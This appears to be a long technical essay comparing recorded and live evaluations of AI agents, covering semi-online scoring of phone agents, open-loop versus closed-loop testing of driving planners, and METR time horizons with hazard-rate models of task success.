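SOP has two parts. Progress is the average share of a task's steps that the model completes before it stops, and task success is the share of tasks it completes entirely.

Qu and colleagues propose a variant called SOEval that continues after a mismatch. If the model's action matches the person's, SOEval adds the model's action and reasoning to the history. Otherwise, it adds the person's action and moves on to the next recorded screen.

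Suppose a model's action differs from the recording only at step 3 of eight. The table shows what each method does.

| Method | History the model receives at step 5 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary recorded scoring | The person's steps 1 to 4 | 7 of 8 steps |
| SOP | None, because the test ended at step 3 | Progress of 2 in 8 |
| SOEval | The model's steps 1, 2 and 4, and the person's step 3 | 7 of 8 steps |
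| Live run | The model's steps 1 to 4 | Depends on where step 3 led |

The SOEval result assumes that the new history doesn't change the model's other answers.

Both methods keep mismatched actions out of the history, so they test only whether a model works well from its own record of correct steps. They can't test self-conditioning or recovery.

### How well semi-online scores predict live results

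Lu and colleagues compared these scores with live success on AndroidWorld using R², the share of the variation in live success that a linear fit on each score explains. R² was 0.934 for SOP, 0.470 for ordinary step scores on AndroidControl, and 0.398 for step scores on GUI Odyssey.

AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of AndroidControl steps and UI-TARS-7B matched 72.5%, but they completed only 16.4% and 33.0% of tasks when run live. Their progress scores on SOP were 17.1% and 28.1%, a gap closer to the live one.

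The advantage over ordinary scores is probably smaller than those R² values suggest. Lu and colleagues don't say how many models the 0.934 covers. Across the nine models they report scores for on all three tests, R² is 0.71 for SOP (averaging its two parts) and 0.50 for AndroidControl steps. Adding a larger Qwen model and a second result for the smaller one, neither of which has a matching step score, lowers the SOP figure to 0.57. Five of the nine models are versions of the same Qwen model, and two of those were trained on semi-online runs much like the test.

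SOP also changes two things. First, the model's history differs from an ordinary one, though mainly in its wording and reasoning, because every action in it matches the recorded one until the test stops. Second, SOP ends at the first mismatch, while the step score gives credit for later steps. Some of SOP's advantage may come from scoring unbroken runs instead of separate steps, and an evaluator could score unbroken runs using ordinary recorded results.

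SOEval changes only the history, so it tests more directly whether the history matters. Across the six models in the table of phone results, its step score had an R² of 0.62 with live success, compared with 0.48 for ordinary scoring. But the two methods' rankings differ only in the order of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. Without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R² is 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for ordinary scoring. The apparent improvement therefore depends on a single model, and Qu and colleagues say SOEval can't replace live testing.

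Two scores can have a high R² and still differ widely. UI-S1-7B, the agent that Lu and colleagues trained, fully matched 16.3% of tasks under SOP and completed 34.0% of live tasks. Live success was higher in all 11 results with both scores. The tasks differ, but we would expect higher live success if strict matching rejects valid actions. A score that is far too low can still rank agents correctly if it is too low by a similar amount for all of them.

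### What the model's own history changes

In the main comparison by Qu and colleagues, all eight models scored higher on recorded trajectories when given their own history, by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points. In speech enhancement, by contrast, self-generated tokens make scores worse. The gain makes sense because SOEval adds the model's own actions only when they are right, and a model may continue its own style of reasoning more easily than a bare list of someone else's actions.

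The average changes are small, but the changes at individual steps are large. Qu and colleagues sampled each model 512 times per step and measured how often it chose the right action. When GUI-Owl-7B received its own history, its chance of choosing correctly rose by an average of 45 percentage points on the steps that improved and fell by an average of 39 on the steps that got worse. They also varied how much of the history came from the model. Scores rose as the model's share increased, and recent steps mattered more than early ones.

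The history also matters in training. Lu and colleagues trained the same model in two ways, both using reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions. The table shows percentages.

| Training | AndroidControl steps matched | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 52.7 | 14.9 |
| With the person's history | 59.0 | 15.7 |
| With the model's own history | 66.8 | 30.4 |

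Training on the person's history improved the step score by more than six points but live success by less than one point, or about one task out of 116. Engineers see a similar pattern when they train a model on one-step errors and then run it freely. But the own-history method also rewarded actions for the correct steps that followed them, so the history doesn't explain the whole gain. In a separate test of the training settings, removing that reward lowered SOP progress from 27.9% to 22.2%.

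### Accepting several actions or several paths

A more direct remedy is to accept valid alternatives. For AgentNetBench, people reviewed each task and listed several acceptable actions per step. This keeps some valid actions from being marked wrong, but the benchmark still has only one recorded sequence of screens per task. If the agent uses a keyboard shortcut that finishes a job in one step, it gets credit, but the next screenshot shows a menu opened on the slower recorded route.

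A benchmark can follow the agent along another route only if it also has screens from that route. Its recordings then branch, with each accepted action leading to its own next screen. Qu and colleagues cite MobiBench as a recorded benchmark designed to account for several paths.

The number of screens such a map needs depends on whether the routes rejoin. With two choices at each of ten steps, an evaluator would need about 20 screens if both choices always led back to a common point, but 1,024 final screens if they never did. Routes rejoin in many computer tasks, since a menu and a shortcut often open the same window.

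Even a benchmark that includes many successful trajectories doesn't cover what happens after an error. If the agent deletes the wrong file, the benchmark has no screen to show next unless somebody recorded that mistake and its consequences. Even then, it can only show the results of repairs that somebody recorded.

### Restarting from intermediate states

An evaluator can adapt k-step-ahead prediction to test an agent in a working environment. The evaluator replays the first few actions from a recording of a person doing the task, lets the agent act for k steps, checks the result, and then restarts from a later point in the recording.

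When k is 1, this is close to ordinary recorded scoring, except that the action really happens, so the evaluator can judge the resulting state and accept any action that produces the right one. When k is large enough to cover the whole task, this is an ordinary live run. For values of k in between, the agent has to deal with the consequences of its own actions for a limited time.

Suppose an agent completes each third of a 12-step task 80% of the time when it starts from the state the person had reached at that point. If the thirds were independent, it would complete the whole task 51% of the time. If it succeeds only 35% of the time, something that carries over between the thirds must be lowering its success rate. This might be a hidden error that passed the check, or the agent's own growing history. Restarting the agent at different points would help locate the problem. The takeover tests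 described earlier use the same idea but start from faulty states to measure recovery.

Lu and colleagues use a related method in training, though only with recorded screens. When the model's action doesn't match the person's, their system can substitute the person's action and let the run continue. These restarts happen after an error instead of after a fixed number of steps. An agent trained without replacements completed 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks. Allowing one replacement per run during training raised this to 34.0%, and allowing unlimited replacements raised it to 34.5%. Most of the benefit thus came from continuing runs past the first mismatch.

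Restart tests need an environment that returns to the same state each time and a check for each intermediate goal, and both are hard to guarantee. Wang and colleagues report that human-verification prompts, network delays and differences between machines changed the course of their live runs. They ran one agent 16 times on OSWorld with random sampling turned off and up to 50 steps per task. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the date, but 38.6% of tasks succeeded in at least one run, compared with 20.1% in a single run.

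A single live score is uncertain, and several runs give a better estimate. In three runs with a limit of 100 steps, OpenCUA-72B completed 46.1%, 43.9% and 45.1% of tasks, so its overall score was fairly steady. Sager and colleagues recommend a standard measure of task success as the default for comparing computer-use agents. Recorded tests still help identify which kinds of action an agent gets wrong, because a failed live run doesn't by itself show whether the agent misread the screen, missed a button or stopped too soon.

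## Recorded-log tests and closed-loop tests of driving systems

Each comparison of recorded and live scores for computer-use agents covers only a few models. Researchers in automated driving have been making the same kind of comparison for longer, and one of theirs covered 83 systems.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

A planner is a program that takes in the car's surroundings, its speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs a path for the next few seconds. In open-loop evaluation, the evaluator gives the planner a moment from a recorded human drive and compares its path with the human's. The traditional measure is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and the human's. The plan never moves the car, so the next test moment still comes from the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, and its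 next input depends on where it has taken the car. Other vehicles react to the car in some simulators and replay recorded movements in others.

Control engineers use "open loop" and "closed loop" differently. To them, a controller runs in open loop if it receives no measurement of its effect, like a heater on a timer, and in closed loop if it does, like a thermostat. In an open-loop driving test, the planner does receive measurements, but its output doesn't affect them.

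In a recorded-log test, each plan covers several seconds and the next one starts from the recording again, so the test resembles k-step-ahead prediction. A closed-loop test is closer to a live agent's run than to a free run, because the planner receives true observations of the simulated street.

### Planning without cameras on nuScenes

For years the usual open-loop test used nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. In 2023, a small network called AD-MLP matched the leading planners on this test without any camera images, using only the car's current motion and recent path. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the recent path as well. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration, turning angle and driving command. The table compares it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD.

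| Planner | Input | Displacement error | Paths that hit a curb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight at the current speed | Car's motion | 0.83 m | 8.6% |
| Ego-MLP | Car's motion and command | 0.35 m | 2.9% |
| UniAD | Cameras, without the car's motion | 1.03 m | 1.9% |
| VAD | Cameras, without the car's motion | 1.25 m | 3.8% |
| UniAD | Cameras and car's motion | 0.46 m | 1.6% |
| VAD | Cameras and car's motion | 0.37 m | 2.5% |

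Going straight at the current speed had a lower displacement error than either planner without motion data. This is like forecasting by repeating the last measurement, but with velocity repeated instead of position. It scores well because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where a car's velocity changes little in three seconds.

The car's recorded motion also reflects what the human driver saw. If the driver has started braking for a pedestrian, even a planner without cameras can use the recorded deceleration as a signal to slow down. In closed loop the planner doesn't get this signal, because the car brakes only if the planner has already commanded it to. The water-tank measurements helped the one-step predictor in a similar way, since each one already included the heat from the pipe.

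VAD's plans hardly got worse when Li and colleagues blanked all of its camera images, but they became absurd when the car's speed was set to 100 metres per second. Displacement error gave little sign of this dependence on speed. In the curb test, however, Ego-MLP's paths hit a curb almost twice as often as those of UniAD with motion data, even though Ego-MLP had the lower displacement error.

### Scoring what the plan would do

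NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, leaves out scenes that are trivial for a constant-speed plan and scores the consequences of a plan instead of its distance from the human's path. The planner receives one recorded moment and plans four seconds ahead. The software then moves a simulated car along the plan while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP)/12

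NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time margin before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores 11/12, or 92%. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as open-loop evaluation because the planner gets no feedback during the four seconds.

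Simple methods do badly on NAVSIM. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) list a score of 20.7 out of 100 for driving at constant velocity and 66.4 for a small network that uses only the car's motion and driving command. But they also built a planner that gets no images of the current scene, only the car's initial motion and information stored from earlier drives at the same place. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras. The planner drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and the car's initial braking often showed that it should stop.

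A high NAVSIM score therefore doesn't prove that a planner reacts to traffic. Removing the cameras hurt performance much more on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes, where the car's initial motion is a poor guide to what it should do.

### Comparing NAVSIM with Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator built on a game engine. Its driving score is the percentage of a route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over routes. A planner that finishes a route but hits one vehicle gets 60 for that route.

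In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
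| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM and driving scores is 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Lower displacement error is better, so its rank correlation with driving score should be close to −1 if it is a useful measure. For the seven planners with both measures, Wang and colleagues report −0.36, though the values in their table give −0.14. UniAD had the lowest displacement error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

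Of NAVSIM's components, progress had the highest correlation with driving score, at 0.83. The correlation was 0.71 for staying on the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision, and 0.45 for avoiding at-fault collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding at-fault collisions, too narrow a range to distinguish them well, so the low correlation doesn't mean collisions are unimportant.

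With only eight planners, the difference between 0.90 and 0.83 means little. The full NAVSIM score ranks three of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, and progress alone ranks five in the wrong order. The high correlation also depends partly on the weakest planners, UniAD and Hydra-MDP, and falls to 0.77 without them.

The three reversed pairs are SafeDrive with Hydra-NeXt, SafeDrive with VADv2, and DriveSuprim with SparseDriveV2. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop from third to fifth to its caution, which they say earns high safety scores on NAVSIM but penalties for slow driving on Bench2Drive. This explanation doesn't fit the data well, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either planner that overtook it. They also report that the version of the driving score used here leaves out slow-driving penalties and relaxes the time limit. Chance may account for some of the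 reversals, since a planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

They also suggest that small delays compound over a long drive. A slightly slow planner falls only a little behind in four seconds, but on a long route it may miss a green light, wait, and fall further behind. They can't test this with their data, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than the length of the drive. For example, NAVSIM uses images of real streets, while CARLA's images are computer-generated.

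### The same scenes tested both ways

*DriveE2E* (2025) avoids that problem by running both tests on the same scenes. Yu, Yang and colleagues recreated 15 real intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic recorded by roadside cameras. They trained five planners on 400 scenes and tested them on different scenes.

| Planner | Displacement error | Closed-loop success | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
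| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1.0% | 29.0 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10.0% | 48.5 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47.0% | 77.6 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 29.6% | 61.0 |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35.0% | 62.3 |

AD-MLP had matched the leaders on nuScenes but was the worst on both tests here. At busy intersections, a car's past motion is a poor guide to what it should do next. Even displacement error can therefore be enough to identify a very weak planner if the scenes are varied enough. It was not enough to identify the best one, since UniAD succeeded most often despite having the largest displacement error of the top three. The size of UniAD's lead needs checking because its success rates by scene type don't fit the same scene counts as VAD's. The other vehicles also replayed their recorded movements, so these closed-loop results are weak evidence of how the planners interact with traffic.

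### Larger models of one design

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, found closer agreement between the two kinds of test when it varied only the scale of training. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of one design on almost 450,000 hours of human driving. The models predict movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model predicts words, and were trained with teacher forcing. Their loss on recorded drives fell roughly as a power law in the amount of computation used for training.

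They then let the models drive in 30-second simulations, replanning ten times a second. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures followed

η(C) = aCᵇ + K

where C is the training computation, b is negative, and K is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good substitute for closed-loop performance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar curve as the amount of training data grows, with closed-loop results levelling off after about 20,000 scenes for models trained by imitation.

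The Waymo result covers a narrow case. Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human's progress, so the closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation. Baniodeh and colleagues also adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, which removed one reason the rankings might differ. Wang and colleagues write that Waymo found the relationship doesn't hold across designs, but Baniodeh and colleagues didn't test that. They only suggest that differences in design, size and training objective may explain why earlier studies found less agreement.

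### Small errors at junctions

Planners that score well on recordings can still fail many turns in closed loop. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested planners on 269 turns in three simulators built from real driving recordings. Four released planners with NAVSIM scores of about 89 to 92 made acceptable plans for 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed loop they completed between 9% and 68% of the turns, depending on the planner and simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

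When one of these planners, called garage, started from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its plan strayed from a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. That share rose to 12% when it drove from positions it had reached itself.

Planners usually corrected such drift on straight roads. In one simulator, four planners passed 87% to 91% of straight stretches but only 33% to 56% of turns, where they undercorrected heading errors of a few degrees. Gao and colleagues took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to remove the car's heading error, typically by less than two degrees. The car then passed 36 of the turns, compared with three when the plan was rotated by the same angle in a random direction. In the free-run recursion, errors shrank on straight roads and persisted or grew at junctions, so an average over all roads would hide the problem.

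Gao and colleagues improved a lane-keeping model partly by training it on situations it had reached itself. The model initially completed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on recorded human drives raised this to 51%, and a further stage that included DAgger-style training on the model's own situations raised it to 76%.

Closed-loop scores also have weaknesses. The planner WA-JEPA completed 68% of turns in a simulator its developers had used but 9% in another. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes evidence that planners given target points along a route learn to steer towards those points, a shortcut that also works in closed loop. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), learned planners did best on recordings, while a rule-based planner did best in closed loop. The simulated traffic followed rules similar to that planner's, which may have helped it.

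### When a recorded test can stand in for driving

The largest comparison, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), tested 83 planners on recorded scenes and in closed loop. Displacement error explained almost none of the variation in closed-loop scores. Scores based on the simulated consequences of a single plan explained about 70%, and scores from a two-stage test explained about 80%.

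The second stage starts from positions near where the human was four seconds later, up to two metres to either side and with varied headings and speeds. The evaluator prepares these starts in advance. Each start's score gets a weight of

w = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance from the start to the point the planner's first plan reached. With σ² at its default of 0.1 square metres, a start half a metre away counts 29% as much as one at exactly that point, and a start one metre away counts less than 1%. The test thus checks whether the planner can continue from roughly where it would have taken the car. But it includes only one such restart, so it can't show errors that build up over many replans.

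These results support using recorded tests to reject very weak planners and to track larger versions of one design, but not to choose between planners a few points apart, especially on a benchmark where a planner that can't see the traffic scores 91.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The camera-free planners suggest a check for recorded agent tests: an evaluator could remove the screenshots or tool results and give the model only the task and the person's earlier actions. If step accuracy hardly falls, the test barely measures whether the agent uses what it observes. This can happen because the person's actions can reveal what was on the screen, much as a car's braking reveals a pedestrian. Repeating the previous action would be another simple baseline.

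Waymo's result gives some reason to use step scores to compare different sizes of one agent model trained the same way. It doesn't cover changes in training method, which can raise step accuracy but leave live success almost unchanged, as Lu and colleagues found with their phone agent.

Of the methods used to test driving systems, starting the system from positions off the human driver's path carries over most directly to AI agents. Evaluators can do the same with takeover tests, in which an agent takes over a task from a faulty state. They can often put a real program into that state instead of generating an image of it.

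Displacement error has no obvious equivalent for agents. A path ten centimetres to the left is nearly the same path, but there is no natural distance between a menu click and a keyboard shortcut, even when both are valid. Driving errors also tend to start small and leave time for correction, whereas an agent's first error may be irreversible. But evaluators can often run an agent safely in a copy of the software it will use, so they have less need for a substitute for closed-loop testing than developers who can't test an unproven planner in traffic.

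## Time horizons and failure rates measured on whole tasks

Scoring live agents on their finished work avoids the main weaknesses of recorded tests, but the scores cover only the task lengths tested. People often want to know how an agent would do on longer tasks, and to estimate that, they need to know how and why success falls as tasks get longer.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent then gets six runs at every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that lists its results, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rates on a logarithmic scale of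 human time. If t is the human time, the chance of success is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)ᵝ equals 1/4. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third,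 and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The table shows a selection of 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals for the new suite.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Interval, new suite |
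| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% on the new task suite, although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one.

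METR's task suite soon had too few hard tasks for stronger models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

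METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks in November 2026. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on coverage by The Information. Models also had to design new AI evaluations, a task that needs judgment, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

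### A constant hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of the time a person would need for the task. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by h, so h is the agent's half-life. This is the pⁿ formula with human minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

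The model fixes the horizon for any other success rate p at h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 10 seconds |

When Ord wrote, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, which is within the margin of error. Ord judged that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he had not made a formal statistical comparison.

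Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The fit is weak evidence for the last claim, because survival also decayed exponentially in the earlier example, where a tenth of errors were fatal and the agent could repair the rest. So we can't tell from a constant hazard rate how many errors an agent repairs.

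People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with the 6% or so that a constant hazard rate would give for 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that a mixture of more and less able people would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate, and that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could affect the agents' curves in the same way.

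### Ord's revision

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᶜ)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape c determines whether the hazard stays constant (c = 1), falls as the task goes on (c below 1), or rises (c above 1). The fitted shape was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but nearly the same shape values as older ones.

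The next table compares three curves with the same 50% horizon. METR's curve has β = 0.8 here as an illustration.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, c = 0.6 | METR's form, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 of the horizon | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| 1/10 of the horizon | 93.3% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| 100 times the horizon | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2.5% |

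Compared with the constant-hazard model, a falling hazard rate means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones, which makes high reliability harder to reach. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord reports that the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. He leans towards the Weibull and considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

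### Why one curve fits rising, constant and falling hazards

Ord's footnote undermines his revision. METR's curve uses different tasks at different lengths, so it can fall slowly just because some tasks are much easier than others.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Both kinds have a constant hazard, with a half-life of eight hours for easy tasks and 30 minutes for hard ones.

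| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| 2 hours | 84.1% | 6.3% | 45.2% |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| 8 hours | 50.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Both hazards are constant. The failure rate implied by the last column still falls, from 42% in the first hour to about 8% per hour between the fourth and the eighth, because nearly all of the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The fall does not mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through one task.

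*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives each task a difficulty Z that multiplies its hazard, and a run of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z tᶜ). Here the shape c describes how the hazard changes within a task. Zhao proves that a METR curve with exponent β is compatible with any c greater than or equal to β. If β is 0.8, a falling hazard (c = 0.8), a constant one (c = 1) and a rising one (c = 2) can all produce exactly the same curve, each with a different spread of difficulties. The curve shows whether the hazard rises or falls within a task only if β is above 1, which means that the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In that case the hazard must be rising.

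A fitted Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 likewise shows only that the within-task shape is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied in difficulty but all had constant hazards (a shape of 1), a single Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53. More data wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, which remains even if the curve is known exactly.

### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once gives evidence about the spread of difficulties. If the hazard is constant within each task, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as completing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once, because both require two hours without a failure. The two short successes are more likely than the long one if the hazard rises during a task, because each short run covers only the safer first hour, and less likely if the hazard falls.

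An evaluator can therefore compare how often an agent succeeds in both of two runs at one task length with how often it succeeds in a single run at other lengths. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs at length t both succeed is S(at), where aᶜ = 2. For the earlier curve with β = 0.8, both runs at the 50% horizon succeed 33% of the time if c is 0.8, 36% if c is 1, and 43% if c is 2.

When METR runs an agent on the same task repeatedly, the results match more often than they would if the runs were independent. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.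 With constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

Zhao reanalyzed both of METR's public data sets. In his main analyses, no 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. Among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five models on the old suite and nine of ten on the new suite.

Those counts depend heavily on which tasks are included. They dropped to three of five models on the old suite and none of ten on the new one when the analysis used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and that runs of a task are independent. If an outage spoiled several runs launched together, their agreement would look like evidence of a rising hazard. Zhao checked for this by comparing runs from different batches, which was possible for all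 five models on the old suite and five on the new one. The intervals still indicated a rising hazard for all five on the old suite and three of the five on the new one.

### The same steps in a longer task

We can read any of these results as a hazard within a task only if we also assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, it gets through the first hour of a two-hour task 80% of the time and, if it gets that far, through the second hour 62.5% of the time, so its hazard rises. But it may get through each hour it reaches 71% of the time, in which case the hazard is constant within the task and both hours are harder than a one-hour task. The final scores are the same in both cases, and Zhao proves that they can't be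 used to show that the assumption is false as long as each task's chance of success falls when the task gets longer.

He tested the assumption on a task where a program could check every step. The model receives a starting number x₀ and two lists, a and b, and has to compute

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for 24 or 48 steps. This has the same form as the water-tank equation, with coefficients that change at every step. The 24-step version is exactly the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao generated 100 instances, with every value kept between 0 and 9, and ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning eight times on each instance at each length.

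When the task had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs (87%) got them all right, but when it had 48, only 573 of 800 (72%) got the first 24 right. The share of runs that got the first 24 steps right was lower in the longer task for 65 instances, the same for 18 and higher for 17.

The drop appeared in three more experiments with new instances, one of them on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, the chance of a first error in steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. These figures count only runs whose earlier answers were all correct, so self-conditioning on wrong answers can't easily explain the difference.

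A 48-step task has longer lists in the prompt than a 24-step task and requires the model to produce more values. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave the model lists of 48 numbers and asked for only the first 24 values. This required an extra instruction, whose effect he measured separately with short lists. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on the shared steps fell with each change. For gpt-oss-20b, the tasks had 48 and 96 steps instead.

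| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values, without the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

The longer lists accounted for the largest part of the loss for both models. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than in most research on long-context problems. The model may have had more trouble finding the right entry in a longer list, or the errors may have come from its longer reasoning, since it generated 1.42 times as many tokens with the long lists. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Asking for all the values clearly hurt only gpt-oss-20b. Some of that loss came from runs with no readable answer, but a loss remained when Zhao excluded those runs.

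The hazard also rose within the long runs. Zhao's published figures for the first experiment imply that at most 22% of the 48-step runs were correct to the end, whereas squaring the success rate on 24 steps gives a prediction of 76%.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value of x₂₄, the model's error rates returned to those of a short task. This restart is the language-model version of k-step-ahead prediction. It also removed the first half's reasoning from the model's input and shortened the lists, so the correct value may not have caused the improvement.

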